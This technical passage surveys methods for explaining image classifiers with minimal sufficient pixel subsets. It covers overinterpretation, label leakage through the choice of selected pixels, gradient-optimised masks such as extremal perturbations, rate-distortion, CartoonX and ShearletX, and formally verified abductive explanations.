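The subsets also transferred poorly to other networks. One trained copy of ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, accuracy was 25.8% for a second copy with the same design and training data but different random starting values, 27.5% for VGG16, and 29.2% for ResNet20. The reduced sentences in the earlier text experiments transferred much better, although those networks had only three possible labels.

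Carter and colleagues take this to mean that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns, and that each network relies on different ones. Another possible explanation is that the search finds arrangements of pixels that only the searched network responds to. It has many chances to find them, because it picks 51 pixels out of 1,024 after hundreds of thousands of trials on that network. This could happen even though every kept pixel has its original value, which is the difference Carter and colleagues stress between overinterpretation and adversarial examples, images that someone has altered slightly to fool a network.

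### Training new networks on the selected pixels

Carter and colleagues tested whether the subsets contained real evidence by reducing every training and test image to its selected 5% of pixels and training new networks on the results. If the pixels had worked only because of a fault in one trained network, a new network should have learned little from them. New ResNet20 networks reached 92.49% accuracy, almost the same as on full images, while networks trained on a random 5% of each image reached 50.25%. The researchers concluded that the selected pixels are valid statistical signals in the dataset, which hold for new test images as well as training images.

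Retraining also answers a common objection to deletion tests, that the network has never seen inputs with so much missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced a retraining test for this reason in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They remove from every image the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest, train a network from scratch on what remains, and measure how far its accuracy falls. When they kept only a random 10% of each ImageNet image, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored about 0.5%, but a retrained one scored 63.53%, compared with 76.68% on full images. Photographs are evidently very redundant, though the retrained network is again not the network under study.

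In the overinterpretation study, Carter and colleagues trained Inception v3 on the selected 10% of each ImageNet image and got 71.4% accuracy, only 6.9 points more than the 64.5% from a random 10%. The random pixels did slightly better when the right class only had to be among the network's top five guesses, with 85.4% against 83.7%. This is possibly because the search keeps evidence for the predicted class and discards evidence for the others, so when the prediction is wrong, the remaining pixels are a poor guide to the next guess.

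### Whether the choice of pixels reveals the answer

Label leakage could also explain the retraining result. The selecting network processed the whole image before the search decided which pixels to keep, so the choice of pixels may reveal that network's prediction. If a search always kept the top-left pixel of dog photographs and the bottom-right pixel of cat photographs, a new network could classify every image correctly from the position of the kept pixel, whatever its colour. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the choice of 51 positions out of 1,024 can convey about 290 bits of information, far more than the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten classes.

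In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined L2X, which trains one network to select pixels and a second to classify the image from them. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single selected pixel per image. One pixel of a digit cannot contain that much evidence, so the first network was classifying the digit and passing its answer to the second through the pixel's position. The researchers warn that a network retrained on such selections can also learn to read the answer from the pixels' positions.

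In L2X, training rewards the two networks for agreeing on a code. Backward selection involves no such reward, so a code could arise only as a by-product of the way the selecting network responds to masked images. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that by-products of this kind can be large. They took masks that common gradient-based explanation methods had produced for CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images. (A mask can give away the class quite innocently, for example by tracing the outline of a horse.)

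They also derived an equation that separates the two sources of information:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. C is the class, M the mask and x′ the reduced image. The left side is all the information about the class that a retrained network could use. The terms on the right are the information that the pixel values add once the mask is known, the information in the mask alone, and a correction for any information the mask would add to the reduced image. If the fill-in is a constant, the mask can be read off the reduced image, so the correction is zero and the mask's information counts in full. This applies to the test by Carter and colleagues, who filled every gap with the same value.

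Their own supplementary results give more direct evidence. They trained each kind of network on subsets that the other kinds had selected:

| Network that selected the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.48% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 94.76% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 93.27% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |

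Carter and colleagues read this as evidence that the signals do not depend on any one network design. But the new networks' accuracy depends mainly on which network selected the pixels. A small ResNet20 reaches 92.52% accuracy when trained and tested on full images, but 94.88% when trained and tested on the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 selected. ResNet18 loses its usual advantage when it learns from subsets that ResNet20 selected. The most natural explanation is that the new networks learn to recover the selecting network's prediction. *Don't be fooled* (2023) treats a similar pattern, in which selected features give better predictions than the full input, as a sign of leakage if estimation error is too small to explain it.

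The pixel values still carry some information about the class. Random masks are unrelated to the class, and *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) uses this property to guarantee that its masks leak nothing. The 50.25% accuracy from random subsets, five times the level of guessing, must therefore come from pixel values. The source of the other 42 points is disputed. They could come from more informative pixels, from a choice of pixels that encodes the class, or from both.

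### Tests that could separate the two explanations

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the question into a precise condition. Let S be the selected positions, a the values found there and y the label. An explanation method encodes the label if, for some of the selections it makes,

q(y | x_S = a, S was selected) ≠ q(y | x_S = a)

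The right side is the probability of the label given only the pixel values. The left side is the probability given those values and the fact that the method chose to show these pixels. In their example, a method shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. Neither fact has much to do with pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can make the diagnosis by seeing which one is shown.

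Retraining on the selected pixels measures how well a classifier can use both the pixel values and the choice of pixels, but Carter and colleagues need to measure the pixel values alone. Jethani and colleagues proposed estimating this with EVAL-X, which trains a separate classifier on images with randomly chosen pixels missing. The classifier learns to handle missing pixels but can't learn to infer the class from which pixels were selected. If it scored about 90% on the selected CIFAR-10 pixels, the evidence would be in the pixel values. If it scored near 50%, most of the retraining result would come from the selection. The accuracies of 26% to 29% on subsets from another network can't distinguish between these explanations, because those networks had trained only on complete images.

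Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode the label, but that an encoding explanation can still outscore a non-encoding one. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploited this on film reviews. Its explanations contained ten words picked only for their association with the predicted label, and the EVAL-X classifier scored 83.7% on them. Puli and colleagues' alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the extra information in the selection. With a large enough penalty, every non-encoding explanation outscores every encoding one, but in practice the penalty has to be estimated. Puli and colleagues also prove that the remove-and-retrain test of Hooker and colleagues can give its best score to an encoding explanation. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that this test is also biased towards blurry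 explanations.

A simpler test is to repeat the experiment of Rong and colleagues with the masks from backward selection. High accuracy from the masks alone would show that the positions of the kept pixels are enough to predict the class. Even if accuracy were low, the search could still leak the class in a subtler way, through the pixel values it keeps. For example, it might keep the few blue pixels in any image that the network classifies as a ship. Researchers could check for this by running the search towards a randomly chosen wrong class for each image. If new networks could learn to predict that class from the result, high accuracy after retraining would be weak evidence of what the original photograph showed.

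Researchers can also make it harder for a network to detect which pixels were removed. Rong and colleagues fill each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise. They ranked eight explanation methods in two ways, by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first. With a constant fill-in, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 after retraining. The new fill-in raised the correlation to 0.61. Interpolation may work less well when only 5% of the pixels are left, since most gaps then have no original neighbours.

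Two more published results are suggestive but not conclusive. When Carter and colleagues randomly shifted and mirrored the training subsets, new ResNet20 networks still reached 92.26%, so any code does not depend on exact positions, though it could use rough ones. New ResNet20 networks trained on selected pixels scored 21.0% on full images, below the 38.7% of those trained on random pixels, but for VGG16 the order was reversed.

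Leakage seems likely to explain a good part of the retraining result, though these numbers are not enough to determine how much. It does not affect the earlier finding that the original networks were confident on a few dozen pixels, because that was measured without retraining.

### Remedies and newer networks

Carter and colleagues tried two remedies and judged both by whether the sufficient subsets grew, since people recognised larger subsets more often. The first was to average the outputs of several networks. Averaging five ResNet18 networks scored 96.07%, compared with 95.17% for one, and the sufficient subsets were larger. Some growth is to be expected, because a subset that is sufficient for one network is rarely sufficient for another, and the search now has to find pixels that work for several networks at once.

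The second remedy was input dropout, which deletes a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing. Like the first remedy, it made the subsets larger. Accuracy fell by one to three points on ordinary images but rose by five to six on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ones. That gain is better evidence of improvement than the larger subsets, because nobody tested whether people could classify the subsets from these networks.

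Bassan, Gur and Eliav (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, train a network to output a small sufficient subset along with each prediction. The training loss penalises wrong predictions, subsets that fail to preserve the prediction, and large subsets. For comparison, they ran the original method on ordinary networks and found subsets covering 0.87% of the image on CIFAR-10 and 0.15% on ImageNet. They then held those pixels fixed and searched for small changes to the others that would alter the label. The search found no such change for 84.6% of the CIFAR-10 subsets and 77.3% of the ImageNet ones. On ImageNet, their own network's subsets covered 0.46% of the image and passed this test 80.9% of the time, but the network's accuracy was 4.7 points lower. Training the selection and the prediction together resembles the setup that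 produced a code in L2X, so these subsets need the same checks for leakage, at least when the fill-in makes the mask visible.

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication on newer networks. It compares 15 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. The search masks large regions first, divides the useful ones into smaller pieces, and then adds pixels in order of estimated importance until the original class is again the top prediction, at any confidence. The average subset ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt network to 25% for an Inception network, and was 5.4% for EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters.

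Subsets from different designs again had little in common. Their overlap averaged between 0.14 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 means identical. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small subsets may indicate overfitting, but they also point out that a network has to handle unfamiliar masked images well to produce such a subset.

The two studies show how much the size of a subset depends on the search. Kelly and colleagues found that Inception v3 needed 23.9% of the image just to keep its top class. The gradient search had needed 9.1% to meet the harder requirement of keeping 90% confidence, though that figure covers only images that the network classified confidently to begin with. The studies also disagree about misclassified images. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for these than for correctly classified images and took this as a sign that overinterpretation causes mistakes, while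 Kelly and colleagues found subsets 2.6 percentage points larger. The difference may arise because Kelly and colleagues included images on which the network was unsure, which Carter and colleagues had left out.

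## Masks found by gradient descent

Backward selection can't undo a bad early removal, even though later removals depend on it. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, can adjust all the mask values at once. Each step moves them slightly in the direction that lowers a loss. The search takes a few hundred to a few thousand steps, and the network stays fixed throughout.

Researchers have used losses that reward a mask either for making the network's score as high as possible or for keeping the score close to its value on the original image. The two losses can produce different masks, because a reduced image sometimes scores higher than the original.

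### Preservation and deletion

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, described two searches. Preservation looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the score of a chosen class high:

minimise λ Σ mᵢ − f(x′)

Deletion looks for the smallest part whose removal makes the score collapse:

minimise λ Σ (1 − mᵢ) + f(x′)

Here f is the score of one class, mᵢ is the mask value of pixel i and x′ is the masked image. For the review "superb acting, moving story", preservation would keep one of the two positive words, while deletion would have to remove both.

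Fong and Vedaldi mostly used deletion, replacing the masked parts of an image with the same parts of a blurred copy. In one photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring each object by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the network. They suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars.

### Why unconstrained masks produce patterns

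Both searches tend to go wrong if each pixel's mask value can vary independently. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the search should have deleted a pole, but it left the pole intact and added sharp, unnatural patterns to the sky that made the network misclassify the picture.

A mask with a constant fill-in can create patterns that are absent from the original image. Suppose the sky has a brightness of 0.8 everywhere and the fill-in is black. Mask values that alternate between 1 and 0.5 then produce stripes of 0.8 and 0.4. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the search can adjust 50,176 mask values, using the gradient to choose the direction of each change. If a small change to one pixel moves the score by only 0.00002, changing every pixel by the same amount, each in the right direction, can move it by about 1. Adversarial examples exploit the same weakness. Natural photographs almost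 never contain such patterns, so training does little to reduce the network's sensitivity to them.

Blur limits the patterns the search can add to an image, because each pixel can only move between its original value and an average of its surroundings. In an even sky these values are the same, so the mask can't add a pattern there. This fits Fong and Vedaldi's observation that constant and noisy fill-ins produce artifacts more easily than blur.

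They also restricted the mask by optimising a coarse grid of 28 × 28 values and enlarging it eightfold in each dimension, which left 784 values to adjust instead of 50,176. A penalty discouraged large differences between neighbouring mask values, and a random shift of a few pixels at each step kept the result from depending on exact alignment.

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, later measured the artificial edges that masks create in 500 ImageNet photographs. They divided the number of edge pixels that appear only in the masked image by the number of edge pixels in the original. Unconstrained masks scored extremely high, and smooth masks scored close to zero. In a photograph of a barn, the unconstrained mask produced a second, artificial barn.

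### Fixing the area

Adding smoothness to the preservation search gives an objective with three terms:

maximise f(x′) − λ · (mask area) − β · (mask roughness)

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object that score, area and roughness have no common unit. Different values of λ and β produce different masks, and there is no rule for comparing them. They therefore fix the area in advance and allow only smooth masks, so the search only has to maximise the score. They use the raw score of the correct class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

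To keep the mask's area at a chosen fraction a, the method sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a template in which the last fraction a of the values are 1 and the rest are 0. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. For five pixels and an area of 40%, the template is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). A mask of (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0, 0.2) sorts to (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9), so its penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. The penalty pushes values towards 0 or 1 in the right proportions without favouring any part of the image. Its weight starts at 300 and doubles twice during the 1,600 steps, so the final mask meets the area target almost exactly.

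Ordinary smoothing would undo some of this, because averaging an isolated 1 with its neighbours lowers it. Fong and colleagues replace the average with a maximum. Each pixel takes the largest value near it on a coarser mask, after a discount for distance. A 1 stays a 1, and the mask can't change faster from pixel to pixel than the discount does. (They use a softened maximum, because an exact one would pass the gradient to very few values.)

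They then repeat the search for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and choose the smallest area for which the masked image scores at least as high as the unaltered image. They call the result an extremal perturbation.

In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image sharp and blurring the rest produced a higher score than the whole image did. Blurring only the region selected by a mask covering about 20% of the image lowered the score roughly as much as blurring everything. For this photograph, a fifth of the image was close to being both sufficient and necessary for the prediction, at least when the removed parts were replaced with blur.

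### Whether a smaller mask would do

Fong and colleagues state that no mask smaller than the extremal one can reach the same score, so a single mask describes the network's response to a whole family of others. This follows from their definition, but only under three conditions that are hard to meet in practice.

The claim covers only masks in the smooth family. This excludes the scattered pixels that backward selection finds, which often cover only a few per cent of an image. The claim also assumes that gradient descent finds the best mask for each area. The search can stop at a mask that no small change improves, even though a very different mask would score higher. If it fails at 10%, a good mask of that size may still exist. Finally, the search tries only six areas, so when 20% is enough and 10% is not, the true minimum could be 11%.

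They also found that, for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score rises steadily as the area grows towards the extremal one. They conclude that networks usually add up visual evidence steadily. However, the test compares only areas smaller than the extremal one. If it used the same six areas, images with an extremal area of 5% or 10% passed automatically, because they had fewer than two smaller areas to compare.

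They compared their method with others mainly on the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a heatmap falls on the named object. A mask of zeros and ones has no single highest point, so they added up masks of four different areas and blurred the sum. The table gives the percentage of hits for two networks on two datasets of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
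|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the image centre | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| RISE (random masks) | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Extremal perturbations come first in one column and second or third in the others. The pointing game is a weak test of what the network needs, since it counts a mask that highlights the background as wrong even if the network relies on the background. For a similar reason, Fong and Vedaldi had not expected their earlier method to do especially well at pointing, because it can uncover misleading associations. The newer masks changed markedly when Fong and colleagues replaced the network's trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer, which is better evidence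 that the masks depend on the network.

### Keeping the score where it was

The rate-distortion method of Macdonald and colleagues penalises any change in the score. For a set S of kept pixels, the expected distortion is half the squared change, averaged (E) over random fillings of the rest:

D(S) = E[½(f(x) − f(x′))²]

The rate-distortion function R(ε) is the size of the smallest set whose distortion is at most ε. If 30 pixels are the fewest that bring the distortion down to 0.01, then R(0.01) = 30.

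Because such sets are hard to find, they use the version for masks and minimise

D(m) + λ Σ mᵢ

by gradient descent. The distortion of a mask splits into two parts, usually called bias and variance:

D(m) = ½(f(x) − E[f(x′)])² + ½ Var[f(x′)]

The first part is large if the average score differs from the original, and the second if the score depends on which random values fill the gaps. Suppose an image has a score of 0.70. Under one mask, half the fillings give 0.90 and half give 0.50. The average is still 0.70, so the first part is zero, but the variance is 0.04 and the distortion is 0.02. Under a second mask, every filling gives 0.60, and the distortion is only 0.005. Comparing only averages would favor the first mask, even though the score under that mask depends on the random values.

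At each step, Macdonald and colleagues approximate the distortion by passing a whole distribution through the network once, instead of running the network on many random fillings. They describe the input to each layer by a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a known mean and variance. The weighted sums in a layer turn one Gaussian into another exactly. The next operation, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, and its output is no longer Gaussian, so they substitute the Gaussian with the same mean and variance. For example, if a unit's input has mean 0 and variance 1, its output is zero half the time and has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The substituted Gaussian puts about a quarter of its probability on negative values, which the unit can't produce. These errors can build up from layer to layer.

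Tracking how all the units in a layer vary together usually takes too much computation. One version of the method treats the units as uncorrelated, and another records the 30 most important patterns of variation. In an example picture of a dog, the second version picked out finer detail in the face.

They compared both versions with seven other explanation methods. Starting from a completely random image, they restored the original pixels in the order of importance given by each method and measured how quickly the distortion fell. They used 50 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and STL-10 (colour photographs), with 512 random fillings per MNIST image and 64 per STL-10 image. The networks were 99% accurate on MNIST and 93.5% accurate on STL-10. On MNIST, the distortion fell fastest with the rate-distortion masks. On STL-10, it also fell fastest with these masks when few pixels had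 been restored, but other methods did better later.

The test ran the network on actual random fillings, so it is a fair check on the Gaussian approximation. It is a less fair comparison of methods, because it measures the quantity that the rate-distortion masks minimise, with the same kind of fill-in, while the other methods were designed for other purposes.

### When the two objectives disagree

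In the dog example from the first section, reduced input A lowered the probability from 0.70 to 0.60, and reduced input B raised it to 0.99. An objective that rewards high scores selects B, while the rate-distortion method selects A because it changes the probability less.

Fong and Vedaldi found that blurring the back bumper in a picture of a truck raised the truck probability from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper in that picture counted against the label. A search for a high score therefore favors removing it. The rate-distortion method penalizes this rise as much as a fall to 0.584. If the aim is to learn what produced an output of 0.717, the explanation should include evidence against the label, so the rate-distortion objective is more faithful.

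The difference may be small in many cases. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, tried four loss functions in a later version of the rate-distortion method. One was KL divergence, and another pushed the probability of the predicted label towards 1. Judging by eye, they saw no significant effect on the explanations. This is probably because networks are often nearly certain to begin with. If the original probability is 0.98, it can rise by at most 0.02, which adds only 0.0002 to the distortion. The objectives should differ more on uncertain predictions.

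They can also differ when researchers use raw scores, which have no upper limit. Fong and colleagues and Macdonald and colleagues both used raw scores in their main experiments. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) point out that adding the same constant to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the scores of two classes rise from 5 and 3 to 7 and 5, the probabilities stay at 0.88 and 0.12, but the first objective counts the rise as an improvement and the second counts it as a distortion of 2.

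### A fixed budget for the rate-distortion method

As in the three-term objective, the weight λ is hard to choose because nobody knows in advance how large a mask a given λ will produce. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, instead limit the size directly by minimising the distortion over masks whose values add up to at most k.

The search uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. At each step, it finds the k pixels where a higher mask value would reduce the distortion fastest, then moves the current mask part of the way towards one that keeps only those pixels. The result is a weighted average of masks that are within the budget, so it is within the budget too.

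On MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels, a mask optimised to select a given number of pixels had low distortion at that number but did worse at others. A mask that works well for 100 pixels may therefore rank the next 100 poorly. To improve the ranking, the researchers averaged masks optimised for several different numbers of pixels. They also tried optimising the whole pixel order at once, which gave the best result on MNIST but took too much computation for STL-10 images, which have 150,528 values each. On STL-10, the averaged masks had lower distortion than the original method at every mask size.

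### Masks over wavelets and sound

Kolek and colleagues' CartoonX method applies the mask to an image's wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels. Each coefficient measures how strongly the brightness changes at one place, in one direction and at one scale. Adding up all the wavelets, each multiplied by its coefficient, restores the image. A few coarse coefficients can describe a large, smooth area, while sharp edges need many fine ones. The search is penalized for the number of coefficients it keeps, so detail adds more to the penalty than a blurry background does. Any detail left in the result therefore probably mattered to the network.

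In a picture labelled "sports car", CartoonX blurred out two dogs and another car. Its simplified images can also suggest why the network made a mistake. When the network gave the label "diaper" to a photograph of a man holding a dog, the dog looked like a baby in the simplified version. Such explanations are the viewer's guesses, and Kolek and colleagues also show cases where the result made no sense to them.

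On 100 random ImageNet images, keeping a small share of the wavelet coefficients gave lower distortion than keeping the same share of pixels chosen by other methods. This doesn't prove that the wavelet version kept less information, since photographs can be represented with far fewer wavelet coefficients than pixels. Computing one explanation took 45 seconds with wavelets, 34 seconds with pixels, and half a second with a method based on gradients alone.

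Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues found CartoonX's blurry areas hard to interpret. Their method, ShearletX, adds a penalty on the brightness left in the final picture and uses shearlets, whose long, thin shapes describe edges more efficiently. It could separate a harp from the child playing it, which a smooth pixel mask could not. They proved that for idealised, continuous images, masking shearlets can't create new edges. In practice, ShearletX created slightly more false edges than smooth masks but far fewer than unconstrained masks.

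The ShearletX paper compared methods by dividing the fraction of the class probability retained by the fraction of the image's information retained. ShearletX beat smooth pixel masks on all three versions of this score. But if masking raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.90, the "retained" fraction is 3, so the score rewards the increases that the rate-distortion method was designed to penalise. ShearletX's objective also maximises the class probability.

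Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, applied the rate-distortion method to a network that identifies instruments from single notes. They split each note into frequencies, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position in the cycle), and searched for the parts the network needed. These included the range from 30 to 60 hertz for one guitar note and from 100 to 230 hertz for one bass note. Some frequencies mattered even though they were almost silent, which suggests that the network also uses the absence of sound.

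They then tested whether a whole class depended more on magnitude or on phase, scoring each from 0 to 1. Guitars scored 0.0 for magnitude and 0.999 for phase, and strings scored 1.0 and 0.0. The guitar result seems to conflict with the result for the single note, where the researchers point to a slope in the spectrum that only guitars have. Both results can be correct if the cues are redundant, like "superb" and "moving" in the film review. Mallet instruments scored only 0.005 and 0.217. Replacing the whole note changed the raw score too little to outweigh the size penalty, so these low values reflect the choice of λ as much as the network.

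### Blur, noise or realistic content

Extremal perturbations and rate-distortion masks also differ in what the network receives outside the mask. Fong and colleagues' pictures show the removed region in black, but the network received a blurred version of it. Blur hides texture and fine outlines but can preserve large patches of colour and the general layout. So when 15% of the porcupine photograph was enough, the network had that 15% in full detail and the rest blurred. Rate-distortion masks replace the rest with random values unrelated to the image, so a mask of the same area keeps less information.

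Random values can also show that an empty area matters. A black fill-in can't do this for black pixels, because replacing them with black changes nothing. On an MNIST image of a six, the rate-distortion masks highlighted an area near the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight, probably because a six has no stroke closing the loop there and random values could add one. In the CartoonX experiments, noise also gave more meaningful pictures than zeros, again judged by eye.

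A coarse mask may depend less on what replaces the deleted pixels. Fong and Vedaldi simplified their deletion masks into plain regions, then filled those regions in 5,000 images with blur, noise or a constant colour. The class probability fell quickly with all three, although the search for the masks had used only blur.

Masking with blur or noise gives the network images unlike its training data. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) make this criticism in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* and instead fill the masked regions with plausible content from a generative model. They report more compact heatmaps with fewer artifacts. Following this approach, Heiß and colleagues trained a network to fill in missing frequencies.

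A year later, three of the same researchers argued against generated fill-ins in the CartoonX paper. If a generative model always adds a car to a scene with a traffic light, a mask can keep the traffic light and leave out the car. The classifier still receives an image with a car, so the mask doesn't show whether the original car was unimportant or just easy to guess. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues rejected generated fill-ins for the same reason. The two sides are partly asking different questions. Realistic content is better for estimating what the network would predict when only the kept part is known, while simple noise makes it clearer that the prediction came from the kept pixels, if the network handles noise sensibly.

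Another experiment by Heiß and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on the values that replace unselected inputs. Their network estimated radio signal strength across a city from signal measurements and a map with some buildings missing. They wanted to know which buildings and measurements had led it to predict a radio shadow behind a missing building. When they set the unselected measurements to zero, adding measurements mostly raised the predicted signal, so the search could only find measurements that raised it. When they instead filled the gaps with estimates from a simpler model, which predicted too strong a signal when buildings were missing, the search found the measurements that lowered the prediction. This version explained the predicted shadow by selecting measurements taken inside it.

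## Subsets proved to fix the prediction

The methods above test a reduced input with one fill-in or a random sample of them, so a different fill-in might give a different result. The strictest criterion from the first section requires the prediction to stay the same for every allowed value of the removed features. Test runs can't confirm this when the values are continuous, because there are infinitely many of them, so researchers need a mathematical proof about the network.

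### The strict criterion

Let S be the set of kept features and let f return the label. S is sufficient in the strict sense if

f(x′) = f(x) for every allowed x′ that agrees with x on S

In the broadest version, the other features can take any value in their domain, so a free pixel can be anything from black to white. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) uses this version and calls S an abductive explanation if it is also subset-minimal. The name comes from logic, where abduction means looking for hypotheses that, together with a theory, imply an observation. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), the network is the theory, the kept feature values are the hypotheses and the prediction is the observation.

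A narrower version lets each free feature change by at most ε. With ε = 0.1, a free pixel of brightness 0.4 can take any value from 0.3 to 0.5. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) chose this version in *VeriX* because they thought unlimited changes might be too coarse to be useful.

For a classifier, both versions guarantee only that the predicted label stays the same. The classifier's confidence in that label can fall a lot, as long as no other class scores higher.

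### Subset-minimal and smallest sets

Suppose a classifier has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output f = (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃. The original input is (1, 1, 1), so the output is 1. The table shows what happens when some inputs keep their value and the others are random, with 0 and 1 equally likely.

| Kept inputs | Chance that the output stays 1 | Sufficient in the strict sense? | Subset-minimal? | Smallest? |
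|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | no | – | – |
| x₁ | 0.75 | no | – | – |
| x₃ | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| x₁, x₃ | 1 | yes | no | no |

With x₁ fixed, the output changes only if x₂ and x₃ are both 0, which has probability ¼. With nothing fixed, it changes if x₃ is 0 and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is 0, which has probability ½ × ¾ = 0.375.

The pair {x₁, x₂} is subset-minimal because neither input is enough alone, but it is twice the size of {x₃}. A search that accepted a probability of 0.75 would rank x₁ and x₃ equally, although only x₃ guarantees the output. At a threshold of 0.6, the search could return the empty set.

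An input can have a huge number of subset-minimal sets. If a classifier outputs 1 when at least ten of its 20 inputs are 1, and all 20 are 1, then any ten of them form such a set, giving 184,756 sets. In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain why one set may not be enough. Their example is a server that goes down if its power supply fails or if both of its mirrored disks fail. An engineer who knew only the smallest cause would check the power supply and ignore the disks. They trained a model to propose families of minimal sets, using only yes-or-no tests of each proposal. They rewarded each proposal for what it added to the rest of its batch, because a penalty on size would have pushed the model towards the single smallest set. They applied the method to logical formulas, chemical reactions and the internal parts of a language model, but not to input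 features.

Most researchers who study input features settle for one subset-minimal set. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), an early application of the idea to neural networks, reported that the smallest sets can be far harder to find.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The usual search starts with every feature fixed at its original value, then frees the features one at a time. After freeing each one, it runs a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no allowed values of the free features can change the label. If the proof succeeds, the feature stays free. If the verifier finds values that change the label, the search permanently returns the feature to its original value.

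In the Boolean example, suppose the search tries to free x₁, x₂ and x₃ in that order. It can free x₁ and x₂, because x₃ alone guarantees the output, and it ends with {x₃}. If it tries x₃ first, it can free x₃ but can't then free x₁ or x₂, so it ends with {x₁, x₂}.

One pass through the features is enough for a subset-minimal result. Fixing more features shrinks the range of inputs that the verifier must check, so it can't break the guarantee. If the search can't free a feature early on, it therefore can't free it later, when more of the other features can vary. The search for confidence-threshold subsets lacked this property, because confidence could fall below the threshold and then recover.

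Most verifiers handle ReLU networks by combining bounds with case splits. Suppose the original label's score exceeds the highest other score by a margin of 0.5 + ReLU(a) − a, where a, the input to one ReLU unit, can be anything from −1 to 1. If the verifier bounds each term separately, ReLU(a) is at least 0 and −a is at least −1, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5. This bound is too loose to prove that the label stays the same, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If a is positive or zero, ReLU(a) equals a and the margin is exactly 0.5. If a is negative, ReLU(a) is 0 and the margin is more than 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, so the label can't change. Each further split can double the number of cases, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of units.

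Wu and colleagues illustrate the search with nine features, tested in order. The verifier proves that features 1, 2 and 3 can all vary together without changing the label. The label can change if either 4 or 5 varies with them, so the search keeps both fixed. It then frees 6 and 7, keeps 8 fixed and frees 9, ending with {4, 5, 8}. For each kept feature, the verifier returns an input that gets a different label, which shows why the search had to keep that feature.

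For a handwritten 2, the search kept some of the dark background along with the white stroke. Wu and colleagues suggest that the prediction depends on certain pixels not being white, since otherwise the digit could be a 0 or a 3. The rate-distortion masks highlighted an empty part of a 6 for a similar reason.

### When the verifier runs out of time

On large networks, a verifier often reaches its time limit before finding a proof or a counterexample. It is then safe to keep the feature being tested fixed. The final set is still sufficient, but it may not be subset-minimal, because it may contain features that a verifier with more time would have freed.

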